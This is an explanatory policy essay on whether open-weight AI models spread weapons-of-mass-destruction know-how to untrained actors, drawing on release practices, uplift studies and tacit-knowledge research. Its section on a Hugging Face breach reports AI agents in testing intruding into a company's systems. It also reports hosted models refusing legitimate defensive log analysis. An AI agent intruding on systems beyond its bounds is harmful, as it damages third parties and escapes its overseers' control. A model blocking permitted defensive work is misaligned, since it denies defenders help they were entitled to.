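# Open-source AI and the spread of weapons-of-mass-destruction knowledge to people without formal training

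## What open AI shares and who the untrained actors are

Open-source AI is the practice of publishing parts of an AI system, such as its code, training data or trained model, so that anyone can download, study and change them. The practice comes from software and science, where researchers have long shared methods and results so that others can check and build on them. Companies, universities and volunteers have released hundreds of thousands of AI models this way. Most do routine tasks such as transcribing speech, sorting text or drawing pictures. Some of the more capable models also answer technical questions in biology and chemistry. This ability is dual use, meaning it can be used for good or harm.

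Governments have spent decades trying to prevent the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which is the spread of these weapons and of the means to make them. Many of their controls restrict materials and equipment, and rely on few people having the training to use either. An AI model that anyone can download might substitute for part of that training. Whether sharing a scientific or AI resource becomes proliferation depends on exactly what someone publishes and what the recipient still lacks.

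### The things people share

"Open AI" covers several different things. A paper describes a method in words and equations. Code is the program that trains or runs a model. A dataset is the collection of texts, images or measurements used to train it. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A derivative is a model that someone else makes from published weights, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data to change what the model does. With hosted access, the user sends requests to the servers of the developer or another provider and gets answers back, without receiving any files.

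These objects leave the recipient with very different amounts of work. The weights are the finished product, whereas someone who has only the paper must rebuild the system. For a leading model, that means a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Most arguments about open AI and weapons are therefore about weights.

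The other components still matter. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished the model itself from components that help people analyse its risks (descriptions of the training data, results of tests) and components that help people replicate it (training code, configuration settings). These groups overlap, since auditors and people trying to replicate the model both want the original training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that benefits and risks depend on the particular combination of components that a developer makes public. Asking only whether a model is open is therefore a poor way to judge its danger.

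### From closed to fully open

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a completely public one. The levels below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the example in the last row comes from Solaiman. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw access? |
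|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | No access to withdraw |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one interface | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Connect other software to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the provider | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
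| Weights, data and code, with licence restrictions | Also study how the developer built it | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | All of this without use restrictions | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | No |

Users can reach a hosted model only through someone's servers, whereas anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) treats the break between these two types in the last column as the important boundary. The developer of a hosted model can tighten filters, cut off a user or switch the model off, but has none of these options once the model is open-weight.

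Newspapers and companies often call the second kind "open-source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they have no right to share, but they must describe it fully.

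Meta's Llama models, probably the best-known "open-source" AI for some years, do not meet this standard. Their licence restricts use, and Meta published the code that runs them but not the code that trained them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" because "open-source" overstates how much outsiders can see.

Read strictly, the words "for any purpose" mean that a model whose licence forbids weapons work is not open-source, because the licence takes away the first freedom. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in the field still disagree about whether some restrictions on use are compatible with open-source principles.

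Developers have moved towards publishing a model's weights and little else. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Up to 2022, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in their sample of popular models. By 2025 the figure was about 39%. This shift is bad for security because outsiders could use disclosed data to check whether hazardous material went into a model, while withholding the data doesn't stop a person bent on misuse, who needs only the weights.

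### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a model and uploads it to a repository, where other people download it, modify it and upload their own versions. Hosting firms run some of these versions on their own machines and sell access. The end user may never deal with the original developer.

The repositories are very large. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users, more than two million public models and over half a million datasets in 2025. The company later counted more than three million models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page. Most models are rarely downloaded. When Longpre and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 200 downloads, they removed over half of the models then on the platform but only 2.4% of the downloads.

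In the same data, companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% in the years to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no listed affiliation rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. More intermediaries now operate between developers and users. Many of them quantise models, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. A popular model can also have a very large number of derivatives. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 Hugging Face report, gives 151,448 for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day.

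An untrained person with a laptop often has no direct access to the strongest of these models. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, so a minority with powerful hardware pulls the average up. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that produced the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes large open models and has an interest in this conclusion, though the hardware barrier is real.

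The hardware barrier is also temporary, and other people are lowering it. Intermediaries shrink large models, and hosting firms remove the need for users to have their own hardware, though these firms can monitor use and refuse requests, which isn't possible with a private copy. The most advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A capability found only in closed models today is likely to be available in a downloadable model fairly soon, and in one that runs on modest equipment some time after that.

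### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model is a set of files, and every copy works as well as the first. If a developer regrets a release, the repository can delete the model's page, which stops many casual users who would not look further. But copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere remain, and a motivated person can find one. Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a company can release a closed model at any time but can never undo the release.

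A developer cannot reliably fix an open-weight model after releasing it. When a hosted model has a flaw, the host fixes it once and every user gets the fix. With open weights, the developer can publish an improved version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. Harmful modified versions can also circulate, so one capable person's work may reach many people who could not have done it themselves. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model.

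Developers have tried several ways to restrict or slow release. Licences can prohibit certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the terms forbade it. Some developers make people accept conditions or apply before downloading. Solaiman considers this gating an unreliable technical barrier because approved researchers share files within their own circles, but she thinks it still deters some people. Other developers release in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went. In 2022 Stability AI planned a similar staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion, beginning with a hosted version, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

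Staged release allows time for study, but the last stage is as irreversible as any other release. Thieves or insiders might take weights that are kept private, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A company that misjudges a hosted model can correct the mistake within days, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model, which can affect people in every country for as long as the files remain useful.

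### From intention to harm

The four classes of WMD are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, often abbreviated as CBRN. Chemical weapons use toxic substances to injure or kill. Biological weapons use toxins or pathogens, such as bacteria and viruses, to cause disease or death. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. AI developers don't worry about all four equally. Zhang read twelve companies' published safety policies and found that they describe possible chemical and biological attackers in more detail than radiological and nuclear ones. A plausible reason is that a nuclear weapon requires special material that few states have and all of them guard, so better information alone does little to help someone build one.

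Broadly, any weapons effort involves planning, obtaining materials, production and use. Planning depends mostly on information, so a language model that gathers and explains scattered sources could directly help with it. Obtaining materials depends on money, suppliers and legal controls, while production requires equipment and practised people as well as instructions. Researchers have studied AI's effect on use the least. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio calls this operational side less well understood in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which reports that most evaluations look at design and production. An effort fails if any stage fails, so a model's excellent answers to planning questions do not show that its user could complete the other stages.

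Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and publications. Increases that each look acceptable can add up over many releases. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Specialists disagree about how much of it AI can replace.

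### People outside institutions

An untrained actor is a person or group without formal scientific education or institutional laboratory experience in the relevant field. This definition excludes some of the most dangerous actors.

A lone novice may have strong harmful intent but has no relevant training, little money and no organisation. A self-taught hobbyist has studied the subject, perhaps owns some equipment, and almost always wants only to understand or make something. An organised group can pool money, divide the work, try again after failures and recruit the trained people it lacks. A trained insider already has the education and legitimate access to a laboratory, and differs from colleagues only in intent. A state has all the resources and can run a programme for years, so a downloadable chatbot presumably matters least to it.

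Skill with AI and knowledge of science are separate. Zhang lists them as two of six attributes of a threat actor, alongside organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Someone may be able to retrain a language model without knowing any biology, and many biologists don't know how to retrain one.

Companies that test for misuse define beginners differently. In the policies that Zhang collected, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", which could be almost anyone. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of a basic technical background, and OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Some of these definitions would count a chemistry graduate as a novice, even though that person is trained in chemistry. Findings about "novices" may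 therefore overstate what a person with no scientific education could do. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

How much a model helps an untrained person also depends on its type. A general chatbot explains things in ordinary language. Biological design models are trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design molecules, and their users need to know what to enter and how to read the result. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, searched the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and was soon confused. For now, such tools help experts far more than beginners. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British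 think tank, expects that to change over the next few years as AI agents learn to operate the tools and explain the output.

How much this matters depends on whether attacks are rare because few people have the skill or because few want to commit them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that lack of skill now prevents many attacks, and that powerful AI would give that skill to malicious but otherwise average people, of whom there may be many. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so skill by itself does not produce attackers. But people who spend years earning a doctorate are not a random sample of the population, and Amodei's worry is about people who would never have earned one.

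Both sides can agree that the great majority of people who work outside institutions are harmless and often useful. They include students, independent researchers and members of community laboratories, which are shared spaces where the public can learn biology. They also build much of the open AI ecosystem. Many of the unaffiliated developers whom Longpre and colleagues counted started by teaching image generators new artistic styles. A rule that treated the lack of an institutional affiliation as a sign of danger would mostly affect harmless people, and it would miss dangerous insiders who have access to a laboratory.

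## What science, safety research and defence gain from open release

Some of the benefits of open models would remain under managed access, in which the developer releases a model only to users it has checked instead of letting anyone download the weights. Restricting a dangerous model does much less harm if the people who benefit from it could still use it this way.

### Reuse in science

Science moves faster when researchers can check a result and build on it without repeating the work. Economists have studied this most closely with AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape largely determines what a protein does and where a drug might attach. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had published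 only about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predictions. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

Two studies of AlphaFold 2's effect on experimental structural biology seem to disagree. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Hill and Stein counted every experimental structure in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, and found that the overall rate had barely changed. Both results can be true if the people who adopted AlphaFold were already more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this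 problem, but they still describe their results as associations. Google DeepMind supported their study, although the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, states that it kept full control of the method and the report. Hill and Stein's count is the safer guide to how much total output changed.

After AlphaFold, scientists changed which proteins they studied. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that already had one, for which the predictions added little. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second. Experimenters also began using predictions as starting templates to work out new structures. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that by the end of the period, more than half of the structures with no similar solved protein used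 AlphaFold templates. Early-stage drug research on the newly predicted proteins showed no comparable rise after three years.

Much of this benefit came from scientists downloading AlphaFold's predictions, which an institute could have supplied without publishing the model. The code helps people whose protein is missing from the database or who want to extend the method. For the newer AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind offers non-commercial researchers a hosted service, which had made more than 8 million predictions for thousands of them by November 2025 (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold*). Hosted access is worse for reproducibility because the provider may change or retire the model, whereas a researcher who keeps the weights can rerun the same version years later. But giving the weights to vetted researchers would solve that problem without publishing them.

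### Cost and private data

Open weights can lower costs because hosting firms compete on price to run the same model, and users with suitable hardware can run it themselves without paying a host. In July 2026, a group of mostly American technology companies argued in an open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that organisations can use small, cheap open models for everyday tasks and pay for the most powerful models only when a problem needs them. They gave no figures for the savings. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as approaching the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost. Some of that cost difference may come from cheaper development rather than from open weights.

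Local use also protects private data. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient records to an outside company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya includes sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the professional uses for which open models remain important. These uses require only a private copy of the weights, so a developer could vet a hospital and license the model to it. Small organisations might struggle to get such a licence, and each licensed copy could leak. Summarising records rarely takes a model that could help with weapons, so a rule that restricted only the most dangerous models would preserve most of this benefit.

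### Poorer countries and people outside institutions

More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million people in low- and middle-income countries, according to Hassabis and colleagues. These are the developer's own figures, and they measure use rather than discoveries. *AI-qualizing Science*, a preprint that used AlphaFold as its test case, finds some evidence that lower-ranked universities increased their share of high-impact protein research. Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, argue from the same example that fair adoption takes sustained investment in infrastructure, training and institutions as well as access. A lower-ranked university may still have laboratories and trained staff that institutions in the poorest countries lack.

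Hassabis and colleagues also describe two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, who taught themselves structural biology with no prior training, using online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic. They have since published 15 research papers. Their story is a good argument for openness, but it also shows why people worry about untrained actors, since two beginners learned to produce publishable work with free tools and tutorials. Learning to study proteins on a computer is, however, very different from learning to make something in a laboratory.

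A free hosted tool often serves people with weak computers better than a large download. But managed access requires vetting, which can shut people out. An independent student has no employer to vouch for them, and a provider can exclude a whole country. These users already have alternatives for many everyday purposes. UNCTAD (2026), the United Nations trade and development body, cites an estimate that about 55% of available AI models had public parameters in April 2025. Restricting a few dangerous models would leave most of these available.

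### Independent safety research

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, which ordinary hosted access hides. They can also retrain the model, test whether its safeguards hold, and publish any failures without the developer's permission. The signatories of the July 2026 letter argue that this access lets a broad community find flaws and develop protections, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It is plausible that open weights help in this way, but the signatories give no figures for how many flaws outsiders have found or fixed as a result.

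*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes Grover, a text generator that a University of Washington team built to study machine-written fake news. The team published the code, shared the larger weights with researchers who asked by email, and made them public several months later. Grover could help detect fake articles. But when the team used a detector to filter Grover's output, the remaining articles were harder to detect, so a freely available detector could also help people produce fake news that evades detection.

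The email stage suggests that managed access can support a good deal of safety research. The main weakness of managed access is that the developer chooses who investigates its product, and may prefer friendly investigators. An independent body could make that choice instead. Researchers can also study many safeguards on weaker open models, though they can't be sure the results will apply to stronger ones.

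### Competition and the dispersal of power

Open weights let companies adapt and sell a model that they could never afford to train, and its developer can't take it away from them. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells closed models, agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. It also points out that closed developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. The companies that defend open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and hosting firms can sell access to models that somebody else paid to train.

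Of the benefits of open release, managed access preserves the dispersal of power least well, because the developer would decide which of its competitors could use the model and on what terms. This benefit also conflicts most directly with weapons control. Publishing a weak model does little to disperse power, and the strongest models, which would do much more, at least for organisations that can afford the hardware, are also the most likely to help someone build a weapon.

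### A breach that closed models would not analyse

Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle dangerous material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion into the company's own systems by AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of actions. Staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models. The models' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands.

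The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would usually have taken days. None of the attackers' data, or the stolen credentials mentioned in it, left the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the attackers were agents OpenAI was testing, so keeping a model's weights private had not prevented the harm.

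This case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when closed ones do not, but weaker evidence that only public weights could have helped. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, a form of managed access. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, a hosted model might have accepted the log, though the company would have had to send sensitive data outside its own systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to set up a capable model on their own infrastructure before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

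### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The open letter appeared on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Its immediate causes were the success of Kimi K3 and reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted the letter in his first post on X. That day, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios. The trade publication PPC Land reported 77 signatories in its article on Amodei's reply of 27 July, and Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

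The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, but they consider a ban the wrong response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Their examples come from cybersecurity, and the letter never mentions biological or chemical weapons, so it is unclear whether the argument applies to them.

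Amodei discussed biology in the reply Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips and action against large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

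He disagreed with the signatories mainly about who benefits from broad access. He thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. He feared that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines.

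Amodei presented this as a concern that testing should resolve, and the post contains no experiment showing that a model gives an attacker such help. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting competitors that release open models, though Amodei denies that this is his aim. Mishcon de Reya finds his concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

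### Why a vaccine is slower than a patch

Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side could do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether each side would obtain the knowledge anyway and whether it is able to use it. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread. The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Easy-to-use tools extend the zone to less capable people, and a chatbot could extend it to untrained people if its explanations do replace training.

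Disclosing a software vulnerability usually does more good than harm. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Once defenders know about it, programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and can reach millions of machines over the internet at almost no cost. Hugging Face, for example, closed the hole its attackers had used and replaced the affected credentials within about a week.

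A vaccine takes much longer. Scientists must find a candidate that produces immunity and test it in people. Factories must then make the doses, and health workers must give them to people willing to take them. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but vaccination campaigns continued for years. Amodei's estimate of several years therefore fits delivering a vaccine better than inventing one. An attacker doesn't have to protect a whole population, so the same published knowledge can help them long before it protects most people.

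The imbalance is even clearer for nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a centrifuge, a machine used to enrich uranium, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Publishing it would help attackers and give defenders almost nothing.

Supporters of openness can reply that open biological tools speed up defence as well. Hill and Stein note that knowing the shape of the coronavirus's spike protein helped scientists design the mRNA vaccines against covid-19. Scientists worked out that shape through experiments, so the example supports open science more than open AI. Google DeepMind's *Understanding faulty proteins* lists more effective malaria vaccines among the projects that AlphaFold is helping. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2, but found no such increase for the individual researchers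 who used it.

These examples mostly concern the early stages of research. Better predictions can shorten the search for a vaccine candidate but do much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and delivery. Diagnostics, the tests that identify an infection, may benefit sooner, because a laboratory can adopt a new test without injecting healthy people. Open tools could also help with surveillance, the monitoring that detects outbreaks. Earlier detection would reduce an attacker's advantage if health authorities used the extra time to isolate cases, which they can do even before a vaccine exists.

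Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote in 2020, mainly about fake text and imitated voices, so their method is more useful here than their conclusion. They also leave out economic growth, scientific progress and other benefits unrelated to security, which could justify a publication that makes misuse somewhat easier. But they reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every developer reasons this way, each release looks harmless and the whole field publishes everything. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

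Cybersecurity and biology also have different defenders. Almost every organisation with a computer has to defend itself against cyberattacks, and no developer could check them all before granting access. Vaccine makers, public health laboratories and agencies that monitor outbreaks are far fewer and easier to identify. Managed access could therefore preserve more of the defensive benefit in biology than in cybersecurity, while keeping the most dangerous tools from unknown users. It would work least well for a small laboratory in a poor country, which might be the first to see an outbreak but have no relationship with the company that controls the model.

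## Why published instructions have rarely been enough to make a weapon

Restricting an AI model makes the world safer only if the model's explanations could replace some of the training that a weapon maker needs. Sociologists of science and historians of weapons programmes have long doubted that written explanations can do this. They argue that much of the necessary skill exists only in people and teams, so documents spread much further than the ability to use them. Most of their evidence predates chatbots, and some biologists now think it is falsely reassuring.

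### Copying a laser from a journal article

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, in the mid-20th century. The standard example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could teach through a list of instructions. Scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat them, so laboratory work might seem to depend less on tacit knowledge.

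In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser made a good test case because everyone could see whether a copy worked. The equipment was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had personal contact with people who had a working laser, and advice from an intermediary who had never built one was not enough.

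One reason published instructions have rarely been enough is that even accurate ones can omit details nobody knows are important. Collins gave the example of building a laser in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Visitors to a working laboratory copied a clumsy metal frame that held one heavy component close to the laser. People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put that component on the bench, which made a wire too long, and the laser failed. Nobody had realised that the length of the wire mattered.

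A later case shows how slowly such skill can pass between laboratories even when both sides cooperate. For about 20 years, a Moscow group reported measurements of vibrating sapphire crystals that no Western laboratory could match. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow team still could not match the result. They succeeded only in June 1999, during another visit. They mainly learned patience from the Russians, who would adjust the apparatus for days before believing a disappointing reading. The visits also convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian result was real, so they kept trying through months of failure.

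### Bomb programmes that had the plans

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make these weapons. A later generation would have to reinvent much of the skill, even if the textbooks survived.

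MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known evidence is the Soviet copy of the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain took longer still, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that war had devastated. The four years therefore reflect industrial weakness as well as missing skill.

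In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written. Their first two tests failed. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes the failures partly to inexperience, though the designers had also insisted on trying unfamiliar designs. He adds that, according to news reports, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up the Pakistani programme.

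Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but probably does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly accept that somebody might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. They predict delay and failure along the way, but a determined state can often tolerate both.

### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, the US government's Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might build a nuclear bomb. According to declassified documents quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, it tested whether "a few capable physicists" with no weapons experience and only unclassified information could produce a credible design. The three physicists the laboratory recruited did produce a credible design.

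The experiment is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because the physicists only had to design a weapon on paper and so avoided most of the practical work in which tacit knowledge matters. They also had no fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, but not that three people could have made a bomb.

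The experiment is also weak evidence about untrained actors. All three subjects had doctorates in physics, and the organisers wanted people who lacked knowledge of weapons rather than scientific training. The subjects could tell which public sources were reliable and check one another's calculations. A language model might now help a less educated person follow the same literature, but that person would still need fissile material.

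### Why biological programmes needed years

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks policymakers have wrongly applied nuclear reasoning to biology. Nuclear controls concentrate on materials and equipment. Much of what a biological programme needs also has civilian uses and is sold openly, so officials concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that past programmes could collect the right information and expertise and still fail.

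Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she describes a Soviet virology centre that opened in the 1970s. Its founders recruited leading civilian virologists, and specialists from an existing weapons facility trained them. The virologists still took about five years to learn weapons work. American veterans, whose programme had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

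Iraq's programme had less talent and more fear. Some of its scientists were competent, but in unrelated fields such as cancer research. The government later replaced competent people with loyal ones because it worried about defectors and foreign spies. South Africa put a dentist in charge of one facility for similar reasons. Secrecy also hurts a programme by keeping colleagues apart, since a scientist who is stuck may not know that somebody down the corridor has already solved the problem.

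According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited. Her evidence comes largely from people remembering secret work decades later. Some of them first told her that terrorists could easily make such a weapon, but changed their minds after she had them go through the whole process stage by stage. The details may have reminded them of real difficulties, but a long series of questions about obstacles could also have led them to say it would be hard.

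In 2002, American virologists published an account of making a virus from commercially available materials, and officials feared that terrorists could follow it. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, the biochemist and social scientist Kathleen Vogel reports that others who tried to repeat the work had the written protocols and free access to materials, but failed because they lacked the hands-on skill. Even specialists in that virus found the skill hard to acquire. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon.

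Vogel contrasts two ways of forecasting the threat. In the "revolution" model, biotechnology keeps getting cheaper, easier and more widespread, so weapons soon come within reach of many people. In the "evolution" model, which she prefers, progress depends on teams, institutions and local conditions, and a new biotechnology has typically taken 35 years to become useful. That average comes from commercial products that had to work reliably and find buyers, whereas a terrorist might accept something that worked much less well. Vogel herself warned in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were too imprecise for assessing the threat or designing specific policies.

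The tacit-knowledge thesis also has a limited scope. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja 2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, points out that the book deals with weapons for large-scale use, and that she does not claim nobody could ever make one. Small attacks need much less. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI attributed them to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, the kind of trained insider the thesis would lead one to worry about.

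### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case outside government, because it tried both biological and chemical weapons. It was rich and had recruited science graduates, but its biological attacks failed. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the biological failure partly to the same problems of organisation and secrecy that held back state programmes. Those problems can't be the whole explanation, since the chemical work had the same leaders and the same need to hide from the police. The cult probably also did better with chemicals because it had trained chemists, while the people in its biological programme had little or no relevant expertise, and because chemicals are more predictable than living organisms, which change with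 their surroundings and how people handle them.

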